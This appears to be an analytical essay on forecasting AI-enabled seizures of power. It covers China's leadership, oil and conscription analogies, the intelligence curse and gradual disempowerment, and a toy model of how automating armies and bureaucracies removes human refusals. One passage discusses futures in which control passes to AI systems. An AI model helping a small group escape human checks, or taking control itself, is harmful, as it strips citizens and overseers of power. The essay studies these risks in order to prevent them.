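After Mao Zedong died in 1976, his successors tried to prevent another leader from gaining as much power as he had. The 1982 constitution limited the president to two consecutive five-year terms. The more powerful posts, head of the Communist Party and chairman of its Central Military Commission, had no such limit. But by the 1990s one man held all three posts, and it became customary for leaders to retire from them. Hu Jintao gave up all three in 2012 and 2013. In March 2018 the legislature abolished the presidential limit by 2,958 votes to two. Xi Jinping began a third term as party leader in 2022.

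Under collective leadership, each member of the party's top committee had his own area of policy and often his own supporters, so the leader had to bargain with colleagues. In 2022 Xi filled the committee's other six seats with allies. The committee still meets, but probably no member has both the standing and the wish to oppose him.

The first loyalty of China's army is to the party rather than the state. Political officers share command with military ones, which makes it hard for a general to move troops on his own. This protects the party's leaders from the army but doesn't protect the population from those leaders. It could restrain a leader only if others in the party also had influence over the army. By the end of January 2026, Xi had removed or placed under investigation all but one of the six officers he appointed to the Military Commission in 2022. Outsiders can't tell whether this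 means he fully controls the army or doesn't trust it.

### What institutions can mean in an estimate for China

Courts and elections do not constrain China's leaders, so a forecaster would learn little about what AI might change from knowing only that the country's institutions are weak. China's score doesn't help either, because it can fall by only 0.04.

The remaining checks on power in China all depend on the leader needing other people's cooperation. Senior party members could remove the leader, as they pushed out the party's general secretary in 1987. Soldiers could refuse orders, although General Xu's refusal in 1989 did not prevent the killings in Beijing. Local officials can report success while doing little. Ordinary people can make a policy too hard to enforce. In November 2022, protests against Covid restrictions spread across many cities, and the government abandoned most of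 the restrictions within weeks. The protests were only part of the reason, because the virus was also escaping control and the economy was suffering.

An estimate for China should therefore give the probability that the leader will stop needing the party, the army and the officials. Under this definition, the outcome has not already happened, and the most important variable is how much of the army and administration is automated. Davidson's view that China's leaders have already completed at least half of an executive coup is consistent with this definition.

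Generals and ministers in China, like those elsewhere, would have a selfish reason to refuse to cooperate before the automation was complete. But they would find it unusually hard to act together, because China has no free press or independent courts through which they could all learn at once that the leader had crossed a line, and discussing it privately could end a career. Xi might also hesitate to trust machines that engineers could secretly redirect. Officials' resistance and Xi's distrust could delay an automated dictatorship, but neither gives ordinary Chinese people any control over it.

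### Which differences in design would survive automation

Parliamentary systems can usually remove a leader faster than presidential ones. The House of Commons could vote out a British government in one evening, while South Korea took 11 days to suspend President Yoon after he declared martial law and 122 to remove him. Speed would matter more with AI, because a parliament might have little time between learning of a plan to seize power and losing the ability to stop it. However, a prime minister with a disciplined majority controls both the government and the legislature, as Hungary's did for 16 years. Przeworski found that parliamentary democracies last longer than presidential ones, but he studied a period when every government needed people to carry out its orders, so the finding may not hold if AI can replace them.

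Constitutions that are hard to amend slow down leaders who work through the law. If Germany's Basic Law required both chambers to approve any change in who commands the country's military AI, a later government would need a two-thirds majority to remove the rule. In Britain or Israel, a simple majority could repeal it. But Britain could pass such a rule within weeks, while Germany might spend years negotiating one. If AI replaced soldiers and officials, the systems themselves would have to reject commands from anyone without the required approval for the rule to hold. Otherwise, a leader could break it without needing anyone else to cooperate.

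Conscript armies may be harder to use against a crowd, because conscripts come from every part of society and have no military career to protect. French conscripts helped defeat the Algiers coup, which professional paratroopers had started. But the Chinese army that attacked protesters in 1989 also relied heavily on conscripts, and the troops who entered South Korea's Assembly proved reluctant even though most were professionals. Training, secrecy and the choice of unit may matter as much as conscription. Any protection that conscripts give would shrink as machines replaced soldiers.

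The differences between countries that are most likely to last are in who holds authority before government is automated. Dutch coalition parties, German states with their own police, and the French parliament, which the president can't dissolve while using emergency powers under Article 16, could all insist on separate control over parts of an automated government. Their influence would last if each kept systems, money or approval codes that the leader could not take. Israeli reservists, British ministers threatening to resign and hesitant South Korean officers would lose their power much sooner, because it comes from being able to withhold work that others want done.

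### Protection stops at the border

Sound institutions protect a country from a seizure of power at home, but not from one in a country with much more advanced AI. The Dutch parliament can remove the prime minister, but it has no vote on who commands AI systems in the United States or China. If a small group seized power in one of those countries and used its AI to dominate others, Dutch institutions would not protect the Netherlands, despite their score of 0.77.

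Countries that supply AI hardware would have some leverage over people who usurped power in an allied country. The Netherlands could stop servicing chip-making machines, Taiwan could withhold processors, and South Korea could withhold memory. This pressure would work slowly, because the usurpers would already have data centres full of working chips. They could also threaten the suppliers in return, and the three governments would have to be willing to defy an ally they rely on for defence.

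A worldwide estimate should therefore give most weight to institutions in the few countries that could build the most capable AI. Averaging the scores in the table would be a mistake, because nine well-governed countries could not make up for a failure in the tenth if the tenth had the decisive technology.

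## Does strength measured before AI predict resilience after it?

A country's score on the Liberal Democracy Index may not predict how it would cope with a leader who no longer needed soldiers and officials. Every score, and every democratic breakdown that researchers have matched with a score, comes from a country whose leaders needed people to carry out their orders, so nobody has observed how a strong parliament fares against a leader who doesn't.

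### Two worlds with the same history

Let S be the strength of a country's institutions and N the degree to which its leaders need other people's cooperation, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the country's chance of surviving an attempt to seize power, R, depends on both:

R = a + b × S + c × N + d × S × N

Here a is a baseline, and c is the protection that comes from leaders needing people even where institutions are weak. Institutions achieve b by themselves, and they achieve d only because leaders need the people who back them up. In every past case N was close to 1, so the equation shrinks to:

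R = (a + c) + (b + d) × S

The historical record therefore lets us estimate the sum of b and d, but not either one separately. Suppose the sum is 0.6 (an invented figure). If b is 0.5 and d is 0.1, strong institutions keep most of their value after automation. If b is 0 and d is 0.6, they keep none. The historical record before automation would be the same in both cases. Another thousand country-years of data from that period would make the estimate of the sum more precise, but would not show how much of it is b and how much is d.

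Rulers' need for their citizens' cooperation may also have created democratic institutions. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, cite the historian Charles Tilly's argument that states became more responsive because they relied on citizens for taxes, labour and military service. If so, a high score partly reflects how much past rulers needed their people, and the strength it measures might fade once that need is gone.

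Separating b from d takes cases in which rulers came to need people less. History offers three partial ones.

| Change | Whom rulers need less | Whom they still need |
|---|---|---|
| Income from oil | Taxpayers | Soldiers, police and officials |
| Smaller armies with better weapons | Conscripts | Professional soldiers, workers, taxpayers and officials |
| Automated surveillance | Informers and police who watch people | Police who make arrests, soldiers, workers and taxpayers |

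### Oil and the need for taxpayers

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997. Those that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for income and other differences. He thought oil revenue kept taxes low, which gave people less reason to demand a say in government, and also paid for repression.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo criticised this kind of comparison in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Countries with oil may differ from countries without it in lasting ways unrelated to oil, and a few decades of data can't separate the effects of those differences from the effects of oil. They compared each country with its own past instead. In a 2008 draft, they reported that dependence on oil and minerals was not associated with democracy being undermined or with less complete transitions to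 it.

Andersen and Ross (2012), in *The Big Oil Change*, re-examined that analysis, which uses data back to 1800, and attributed much of the disagreement to the periods covered. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept a large share of the oil money. After governments in developing countries took control of it, oil did hinder transitions to democracy. Who receives the income seems to matter more than whether a country has oil. By analogy, a government that depends on AI revenue is in a different position from one that merely hosts rich AI companies.

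Oil can also make people better off while reducing their political power. *The Resource Curse Exorcised* (Smith 2013) found that major resource discoveries since 1950 raised incomes and education and lowered infant mortality, but harmed democratic institutions. Prosperity under AI would therefore be poor evidence that institutions had stayed strong.

These results do not show how resource income affects a country that is already a democracy when the income begins. *The Political Resource Curse* (Wiens, Poast and Clark, 2014) studied this using data on 166 countries from 1816 to 2006 and a model that allowed resource income to affect democracies and autocracies differently. Greater dependence on resource income made autocracies less likely to become democratic but had no appreciable effect on whether democracies survived.

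Wiens and colleagues attribute this to timing. Canada, Norway, Britain and the United States already had institutions that let citizens monitor and punish their governments when large oil revenues began. The money came too late to prevent those institutions from forming, and they then governed how politicians spent it. If AI works the same way, the strength of a country's democratic institutions before automation matters a great deal. But the study included only 72 changes from democracy to autocracy, and presumably few of those countries depended heavily on oil, so it may have missed a moderate effect on democracies.

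Halvor Mehlum, Karl Moene and Ragnar Torvik (2006), in *Institutions and the Resource Curse*, proposed a reason why Norway prospered and Nigeria did not. In their model, people choose between producing goods and grabbing a share of the resource income, and institutions determine which pays better. Across 87 countries, natural resources slowed economic growth where institutions were weak. The harm disappeared at an institutional score of about 0.93 out of 1, which 15 of the countries reached.

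Their study is about growth, so it supports claims about democracy only indirectly. Their score also depends heavily on how officials behave, because it combines the rule of law, the security of contracts, corruption and the quality of the bureaucracy. That makes it a doubtful guide to a state with hardly any officials.

### Two countries and Norway

*The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* (Masi and Ricciuti, 2019) examined democracy in 12 countries after their oil discoveries peaked. It compared each country with a weighted mix of countries that had similar democracy scores beforehand but had made no giant oil discoveries. India's mix, for example, was mostly Japan and Costa Rica. On average, democracy was 8 per cent lower than in the comparison mix. India and Colombia, the only two countries that had scored above 0.9 out of 1 beforehand, showed no significant effect.

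The Intelligence Curse, a 2025 essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, cites this result as evidence that countries with high levels of democracy avoided the harm. That evidence comes from two countries, India and Colombia, and both scored somewhat lower than their comparisons in later years. Colombia's gap was more than two points on a 21-point scale after 25 years, although Masi and Ricciuti judged that chance could explain a gap of that size. Neither country depended heavily on natural resources, which brought in about 2 per cent of India's national income and 7 per cent of Colombia's before the peak, compared with 48 per cent of Gabon's. The sample did not include Norway or Britain.

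Norway is a milder test than its reputation suggests. The Intelligence Curse reports that oil provides about 30 per cent of the Norwegian state's revenue, compared with 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia, so Norway's government still needs taxpayers for most of its money. Timor-Leste has faced a harder test, because it has paid for most of its budget from oil and gas for two decades. It remains a democracy, despite having been independent only since 2002. One small country proves little, but Timor-Leste's record counts against the view that a state which doesn't need taxpayers must stop listening to voters, and against the view that only old, strong institutions can prevent this.

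Rulers of oil states also have to fear their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both received just over $8,000 per person in resource income between 1995 and 2014, and neither was a democracy. Between 1971 and 2010, child mortality in Oman fell from 159 deaths per thousand births to 9, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue in *From Rents to Welfare* that rulers of oil states provide generous welfare when subversive movements threaten them, as happened in Oman in the 1960s and 1970s.

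The comparison between oil and AI breaks down most seriously here, because leaders with oil money still need people to carry out their orders. A Norwegian prime minister who wanted to use the oil fund to rule without parliament would need officials to move the money and police to keep parliament closed. The sultan of Oman needed soldiers to fight rebels, and he provided welfare partly so that fewer people would rebel. The evidence on oil suggests that established democracies can survive when the government depends less on taxpayers, but it can't show that they would survive if leaders no longer needed soldiers or no longer feared a revolt.

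### Mass armies and the vote

In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage studied the size of armies in thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. Armies grew in the nineteenth century, when railways made it possible to move and supply enormous forces, and shrank in the late twentieth, when missiles and precision weapons made such forces less useful. The French Revolution, often credited with creating the mass army, made little difference to how many people states mobilised. These findings suggest that the need for soldiers rose and fell largely for technical reasons rather than because countries had become more or less democratic.

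*War and Endogenous Democracy* (Ticchi and Vindigni, 2008) explains how that need could produce political rights. Conscripts fight hard only if they expect a reward, but an elite can break a wartime promise after the war. Giving soldiers the vote makes the promise believable because they can then use it to defend the reward. In 1918, after more than three years of war, Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and to many women over 30.

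The link between a state's need for people in war and their voting rights is loose. Prussia conscripted its men for a century while giving richer taxpayers far more weight in its elections. Southern US states kept most Black veterans of both world wars from voting, and New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without needing them for a war.

The cases where the need fell are more informative. Britain discharged its last conscripts in 1963, the United States ended its draft in 1973 and Germany suspended conscription in 2011. None of these countries took the vote away from the people it no longer called up. In the equation, N fell slightly and R did not noticeably fall.

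Other gains may have been less durable. *Taxing the Rich* (Scheve and Stasavage, 2016) argues from two centuries of evidence in twenty countries that governments taxed the rich heavily mainly after mass wars, when doing so seemed a fair way to compensate those who had fought. The top rate of American federal income tax was above 90 per cent for most of the 1950s and is 37 per cent now. Many things besides the end of conscription contributed to that fall. Still, a legislature can change tax rates in any year by passing an ordinary law, whereas people who can vote can use their votes to resist losing that right.

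Japan's samurai had no such protection. Carvalho mentions them as an elite whose skills became worthless against conscripted peasants with modern rifles. Japan introduced conscription in 1873, and by 1876 the government had abolished the samurai's stipends and forbidden most of them to wear swords. Some rebelled the following year, but by then the government had replaced them with conscripts, who defeated the rebellion.

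The Intelligence Curse applies the argument to antiquity. Bronze was scarce, so it armed only a small elite, who fought in chariots and dominated everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large infantry forces, and power spread more widely. It is unclear whether military AI will concentrate power like bronze or spread it like iron. Large autonomous forces that only a rich state can build would concentrate it, but cheap drones that almost anyone can assemble might spread it.

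Voters who were no longer conscripted were still workers and taxpayers, and the smaller armies were still made up of people who could refuse orders. The change also took decades. The history of conscription is therefore good evidence that a right can outlast one of the needs that helped create it, but not that it would survive if all of those needs disappeared within a few years.

### Surveillance and repression

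The evidence on surveillance is more relevant because the technology is AI. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja et al., 2023) matches more than 9,000 episodes of unrest in China with records of local government purchases, and finds that local authorities bought more facial-recognition systems after unrest. People protest more in good weather, so the researchers used weather to test whether the systems worked. Good weather increased protest less in places that had already bought more of the technology.

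In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, Xu Xu (2021) found that digital surveillance in China was associated with more arrests of activists and less provision of public goods. A government that can identify its opponents has less reason to provide public goods to win everyone else's support. This is the reverse of the Omani bargain, and it happened with technology much weaker than today's.

Both studies concern an autocracy, so S was low throughout. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), also by Beraja and his co-authors, compares countries and finds that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than mature democracies to import Chinese facial-recognition systems, particularly in years of unrest. This suggests that strong institutions influence what governments buy when they feel threatened. But Steven Feldstein found in *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019)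 that 51 per cent of advanced democracies used some form of AI surveillance, compared with 37 per cent of closed autocracies. Advanced democracies are richer and buy more of most technologies. Their institutions evidently don't stop them from adopting AI surveillance, so any protection must come from limits on its use.

Police use facial recognition to identify whom to arrest, but officers still make the arrests. China's 2022 protests against Covid restrictions took place in some of the most closely watched cities in the world. Surveillance therefore shows how AI can make resistance riskier while leaders still need people, but not what happens once leaders no longer need them.

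### Choices made while people can still refuse

On one reading, strong institutions only have to work at the right time. A parliament can decide who may command an automated army while soldiers are still human, and courts can enforce that decision while officials still carry out their rulings. If the rule becomes part of how the automated systems work, it may keep protecting the country after those soldiers and officials are gone. In the equation, b would be large because past institutional strength had shaped these systems, even if parliament later lost most of its practical power.

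Wiens and colleagues give this kind of explanation for oil, arguing that institutions that existed before the money arrived governed its use. Forethought argues similarly that some safeguards on AI would be harder to remove once officials had implemented them well and argued for them convincingly.

However, automation may not have a clear date, as an oil discovery does. An agency might replace a tenth of its staff each year without anyone announcing when the staff's refusal to carry out orders had stopped mattering. Even a strong, well-informed legislature could therefore act too late. The oil democracies also still had people to uphold their rules after the discovery, so their success doesn't show that a rule can survive without such people.

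### The intelligence curse and gradual disempowerment

The opposing view is that scores for institutional strength mostly measure how much powerful actors and ordinary people need each other. In The Intelligence Curse, Drago and Laine argue that powerful actors look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes and profits, and because they can affect whether the powerful keep their position, through votes or threats. If AI supplies the income, governments and companies lose the first reason to pay for schools, health and stable institutions. Drago and Laine call this loss of incentive the intelligence curse.

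They expect it to be stronger than the curse of oil. Oil runs out, which gives its owners a reason to develop other industries, while AI keeps improving. Oil fields also need people around them, whereas AI and robots could eventually replace workers, soldiers and officials alike. They suggest watching the make-up of state revenue for a warning sign. In 2022, corporate taxes provided 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. A rise towards the share that oil states get from oil would mean that the curse was taking hold.

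Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose influence over the state without anyone planning it. People influence the state partly through deliberate acts such as voting and partly because the state relies on their work. They think people underrate this reliance because "we have never seen its absence". In their account, states adopt AI to keep up with rivals and cut costs. Politicians then rely on it for advice, drafting and enforcement, and rolling back citizens' rights becomes easier each year because citizens contribute less. People might still vote while decisions moved further from what they wanted.

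They also doubt the obvious remedy, which is to tax AI companies and pay the proceeds to citizens. The payments would protect people's incomes but make them dependent on the state, and they would lose the bargaining power they had when their taxes funded it.

In some of the futures that Kulveit and colleagues describe, control passes to AI systems or to nobody. Those futures are not AI-enabled concentration of power as defined here, so a forecaster should count only the ones in which a small group of people ends up in charge. But drift could make it easier for such a group to take control by weakening the voters and officials who might otherwise stop it.

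### Replies

Democracies already spend heavily on people who bring in little revenue. Public pensions cost rich countries roughly 8 per cent of national income, and governments rarely dare to cut them because pensioners vote. So losing Drago and Laine's first reason might not matter much while the second survives. They could answer that pensioners were once workers, that workers expect to become pensioners, and that a government which ignored an election today would need soldiers and officials to help it. Evidence from pensions can't settle whether votes would still constrain a government that needed no such help.

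Both works rely on the example of rentier states, which fits autocracies better than democracies. The clearest finding in that research is that resource income helps existing autocracies last. Kulveit and colleagues also remark that we have never seen institutions that don't rely on humans. That explains why people might overlook the danger, but it also means that nobody has seen institutions fail for this reason.

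*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while humans gradually lose power. That assumption may not hold, because people who are losing their jobs and influence may strike, riot or elect governments that restrict AI, and any of these could slow the technology down. But they would have to act while such resistance still worked, and a pause that left the new systems in place might only postpone the problem.

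Both works also rely on the claim that competition pushes even well-meaning governments to give up human control, because states that keep people in charge lose ground to states that don't. The strength of that pressure depends on how much of a disadvantage human control creates. A country could keep a rule requiring two officials to approve the use of force for decades if it delays the army by a minute in a few rare operations, but might abandon it in the first war if keeping it means losing every battle against a faster enemy. Nobody knows yet how large the disadvantage will be, and it will probably differ a great deal between armies, tax offices and courts.

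Both positions imply that institutional strength matters most before automation is complete, and they differ mainly over how long its effects would last afterwards. Drago and Laine think democracy is probably a precondition for escaping the curse. They write only that "institutional solutions alone won't be stable", and they would add technology that keeps ordinary people economically useful. Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards.

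### Which strengths have the best claim to carry over

An institution's strength before AI is more likely to predict its resilience afterward if it can shape AI systems before they replace people, or if its power doesn't depend on being useful to the leader. Legislatures that investigate, control spending and can pass detailed laws quickly meet the first condition, as do courts that can rule on a purchase or deployment before it is complete. Regional governments with their own police, revenue and computing meet the second.

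Rights that everyone holds and can use to defend themselves come next. People kept the vote after conscription ended, whereas the samurai lost their stipends after conscripts replaced them. An obedient but law-abiding army, an impartial civil service and a public that pays its taxes willingly give the least reason to expect resilience after AI. They may contribute a lot to a country's stability now, but they depend on people whom AI might replace.

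This ranking differs from the one that past breakdowns suggest. Boese and colleagues found that democracies with strong courts were more likely to survive, but that strong legislatures made no clear difference. Legislatures may matter more in deciding who controls new technology than they did in stopping familiar kinds of decline. If so, the sharp fall in the American score for legislative constraints in 2025 is more worrying when assessing the risk from AI than in an ordinary forecast of democratic decline, and the relatively good score for the courts is less reassuring.

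### Evidence that could decide it

Researchers can study this before any state is fully automated, because agencies automate at different speeds and courts regularly rule against them. A study could record how long each agency took to obey adverse rulings before and after it replaced staff with AI, and compare the change with that in agencies that had not yet done so. Repeating this in countries with strong and weak institutions would give a small-scale estimate of b. If automated agencies in well-governed countries obeyed as promptly as before, that would support the view that institutional strength lasts. If compliance slipped everywhere as staff left, the scores would look more like a measure of how much governments need people's cooperation. Routine rulings about benefits or permits would still be an easier test than an order to give up power.

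New oil democracies can also provide evidence. Guyana began producing oil in 2019 and became heavily dependent on it within a few years. In 2020 it had a five-month election dispute before the opposition took office. If Guyana and Timor-Leste remain democratic through several more changes of government, it will be harder to argue that a state that doesn't need its taxpayers inevitably stops answering to them.

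The most useful evidence may be what legislatures do next. If institutional strength shapes how countries deploy AI, high-scoring countries should adopt binding limits on military and administrative AI earlier than others, and should keep them when a popular leader or a foreign rival makes them inconvenient. If high-scoring countries automate just as fast as others, under rules that one person can change, their scores will have been a poor guide even before AI has fully replaced soldiers.

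## A worked estimate

A small model can show how institutional strength and automation combine. All its inputs are invented, so the results are not forecasts for any country, but they show which inputs matter most and how much the estimate changes when the inputs change.

Suppose a leader's attempt to seize unchecked power succeeds only if four bodies comply: the legislature, the courts, the civil service and the armed forces. Each would refuse with probability r, independently of the others, and one refusal is enough to stop him. The automated share, m, removes that fraction of the refusals. In the armed forces, machines replace soldiers who might have refused. Judges and lawmakers keep their jobs, but their refusals lose effect as machines replace the people who would have carried out their decisions. Each body therefore complies with probability 1 − r(1 − m), and the chance that an attempt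 succeeds is:

P = (1 − r(1 − m))^4

Let r be 0.6 in a country with strong institutions and 0.3 in a country with weak ones.

| Automated share | Success, strong institutions | Success, weak institutions | Weak divided by strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6% | 24% | 9.4 |
| 0.5 | 24% | 52% | 2.2 |
| 0.9 | 78% | 89% | 1.1 |

The figure of 24 per cent appears twice because, in this model, automating half the work has the same effect as halving everyone's willingness to refuse. The strong country is safer in every row, but its advantage shrinks as automation rises. An attempt is about nine times as likely to succeed in the weak country with no automation, but only slightly more likely at 90 per cent automation. If today's scores measure r, they become less useful for forecasting as m rises.

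Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of an attempt each year. The chance of at least one success in ten years is then 1 − (1 − 0.01 × P)^10. For the strong country this is about 0.3 per cent with no automation, 2.4 per cent at m = 0.5 and 7.5 per cent at m = 0.9. For the weak country it is about 2.4, 5.1 and 8.5 per cent. The strong country's 7.5 per cent is not far from Davidson's 10 per cent for the United States, but this is a coincidence, because a different attempt rate would have given a different result.

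The model covers only attempts that have to get past these four bodies. A company that built weapons in secret might not need any of them to comply.

### If strong institutions also slow automation

Each row of the table uses the same automated share, m, for both countries, but a strong legislature might refuse to pay for an army that one person could command alone. If the strong country stops at m = 0.5 while the weak one goes on to 0.9, an attempt has a 24 per cent chance of success in the strong country and 89 per cent in the weak one, and the ratio returns to about 3.7. The score is then informative again, mainly because it helps to predict m.

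Much of the disagreement between analysts is about this link. Two forecasters who both expect 90 per cent automation but put r at 0.5 and 0.7 get similar ten-year risks, 7.9 and 7.2 per cent. If they agree that r is 0.6, but one expects the country's institutions to hold automation at 50 per cent while the other still expects 90, their risks are 2.4 and 7.5 per cent. They could also disagree about how often leaders will try. Doubling the attempt rate nearly doubles every risk, but it does so in both countries, so it has little effect on how much a score matters.

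Forethought's proposals assume that institutions can shape how governments deploy AI, and evidence from oil states gives that view some support. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), like Kulveit and colleagues, predicts that competition will override institutional limits. But it also suggests that countries could protect these limits by insisting that their adversaries keep people in control of their weapons. If such an agreement held, a legislature could require human approval without putting its own army at a disadvantage.

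### Relaxing the assumptions

The four bodies would probably not decide independently. Reliability engineers have the same problem with backup systems. The IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, defines a common cause failure as several components failing from a shared root cause. Rausand and Lundteigen warn in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that such failures can undo the benefit of backups. The simplest way to model these failures, described in PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, assumes that a common cause makes every component fail at once.

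A version of that method works here. Suppose that in a quarter of attempts all four bodies make the same decision, perhaps because they belong to one party or believe the same false report, and that in the rest they decide independently. With no automation, the strong country's figure rises from 2.6 to 12 per cent, and the ratio between the two countries falls from about 9 to 3. At 90 per cent automation, the strong country's figure rises only from 78 to 82 per cent, so correlation matters less when most of the work is automated.

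The model also assumes that machines never refuse. If designers built AI systems to refuse unlawful orders, m would remove fewer refusals, but the refusals that remained might be highly correlated. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that ten AI agents running on the same model had the forecasting power of only about 1.4 independent forecasters. By the standard formula, four government bodies using one model would be equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones. Buying from several suppliers should help, but perhaps less than one would hope. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Answers leaked into the training data may explain part of that, and mistaken forecasts differ from failures to refuse an order.

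One refusal may not be enough to stop a leader, just as General Xu's was not enough in 1989. If a leader needed the cooperation of only three of the four bodies, whichever three they were, his chance of success in the strong country with no automation would be 18 per cent instead of 2.6 per cent.

A constant attempt rate is probably the least realistic assumption. In Zhu's account, plotters act when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, where p is their chance of success, B is what they would gain and C is what they would lose by failing. He treats B and C as equal, so plotters start to act at roughly even odds, far above the model's 2.6 per cent. In the model, a plotter in the weak country gets those odds once m passes about 47 per cent, and a plotter in the strong country once it passes about 73 per cent. Between those two points, a score is very informative because only the weak country faces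 attempts. Strong institutions would mainly delay attempts, which helps only if the country uses the time to limit m.

Real plotters misjudge their chances, so a gradual rule may be more realistic. Suppose the yearly attempt rate is 2 per cent multiplied by the chance of success, so that it is 1 per cent when the odds are even. The strong country's ten-year risk is then about 0.01 per cent with no automation, 1.1 per cent at m = 0.5 and 12 per cent at m = 0.9. Under this rule, automation makes attempts both more common and more likely to succeed. The evidence for selection is only suggestive. Zhu tested whether unmeasured factors that encourage attempts also help them to succeed, and found a relationship that chance could easily explain.

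Some changes move the likelihood of a coup attempt and its chance of success in opposite directions. *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état* starts from the expectation that a generously funded army is less willing to stage a coup but more capable of one.

Democratic backsliding lowers r before anyone makes an attempt. Suppose r starts at 0.6 and falls by 0.03 a year, with the attempt rate again constant at 1 per cent. With no automation, the decline raises the ten-year risk from 0.3 to 0.9 per cent. If r stays at 0.6 and m rises by 0.1 a year, from 0 to 0.9, the risk is 2.8 per cent. If both happen together, it is 3.6 per cent. A forecaster should therefore watch the direction of a country's score as well as its level. LSE's *Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup?*, a student project covering 150 countries, similarly found that rapid shifts in political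 and economic conditions predicted coups more reliably than long-run levels alone.

A successful seizure may not last. Suppose opponents reverse half of all successful seizures when m is 0, and this share shrinks in proportion as m rises. The strong country's ten-year risk of a lasting seizure is then 0.1, 1.8 and 7.2 per cent at the three levels of automation. Reversal is least likely at the highest level of automation, where the risk of seizure is also greatest, because a loyal automated force could suppress uprisings, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also warns.

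Failed attempts can also change r. Timoneda and his co-authors found that dictators who survive a coup often concentrate power rapidly afterward, so a failed coup may leave fewer people able to refuse the dictator's next order. Their study covers only dictatorships. In South Korea, where the leader was the plotter, the prison sentences that followed probably raised r.

### Revising the inputs after news

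News often concerns only one of the four bodies, so it helps to give each body its own r and multiply the four chances of compliance. The table starts with the strong country's values and changes one body's r at a time.

| Change | Success at m = 0 | At m = 0.5 | At m = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6% | 24% | 78% |
| Legislature's r rises to 0.7 | 1.9% | 22% | 77% |
| Civil service's r falls to 0.4 | 3.8% | 27% | 80% |

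How the losers of an election behave is evidence about r in general. Someone who thinks a country is equally likely to be the strong one or the weak one should give an attempt a 13 per cent chance of success with no automation. In the earlier example about the 2026 midterms, which also used invented probabilities, confidence in strong institutions rose from 50 to 61 per cent if the losers accepted a landslide, or to 82 per cent if they accepted a very close result. The chance of success would then fall from 13 per cent to about 11 per cent after the landslide, or about 6 per cent after the close result. At m = 0.9, the landslide would lower the estimate only from 83 to 82 per cent.

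Which party won is separate evidence, mostly about the legislature. The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026) reports that Democrats also won 56 Senate seats and plan a "vast oversight agenda". That justifies raising the legislature's r, but not the army's. Democrats could also lower future m if they restrict spending on autonomous weapons. The adjustment to m should be smaller until Congress acts, because the president can veto its bills.

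**A court ruling on presidential power.** After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can fire more officials for refusing, so the civil service's r should fall. The third row of the table shows the effect of a large fall. The courts' r should fall if the president ignores a ruling without consequences, but not merely because he won this case, since independent judges can sincerely agree with him.

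Rulings on immunity instead reduce C, which is what a president would lose if an attempt failed. If a ruling halved C, an attempt would look worthwhile to him once its chance of success passed one in three. In the strong country, this would lower the threshold for m from 73 per cent to 60 per cent.

**A large deployment of autonomous systems.** On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command led by a four-star officer. IANS's *US plans millions of drones for future wars* reports that he expects the military to have hundreds of thousands of one-way attack drones this year and millions later, though Congress has yet to approve much of the money.

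These numbers alone justify only a small rise in m, because drones that each need a willing operator add nothing to it. The rise should be much larger if one headquarters can launch thousands of drones without operators, especially drones suited to use inside the country. In the strong country with no other automation, raising m for the armed forces from 0 to 0.2 increases the chance of success from 2.6 to 3.3 per cent, and raising it to 1 increases the chance to 6.4 per cent. The 6.4 per cent figure still assumes that the other three bodies could stop a leader whose army never refuses orders. If he could overpower them, the chance would be close to 100 per cent, and the four-body model would no longer apply.

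How the command is created is also evidence about whether institutions limit automation. A new combatant command needs a statute. But *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the project's leaders wrote on 30 November that the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not legislate. They want the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027.

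A forecaster should become more confident that strong institutions slow automation if Congress passes a law that requires human approval for attacks and divides control of the weapons, and less confident if the Pentagon goes ahead with automation without such a law and Congress still pays for it. If she gives a 50 per cent chance that American institutions will hold m at 0.5 and a 50 per cent chance that m will reach 0.9, the ten-year risk is about 5 per cent. The risk rises by about half a percentage point for every ten points of confidence she loses that institutions will hold m at 0.5.
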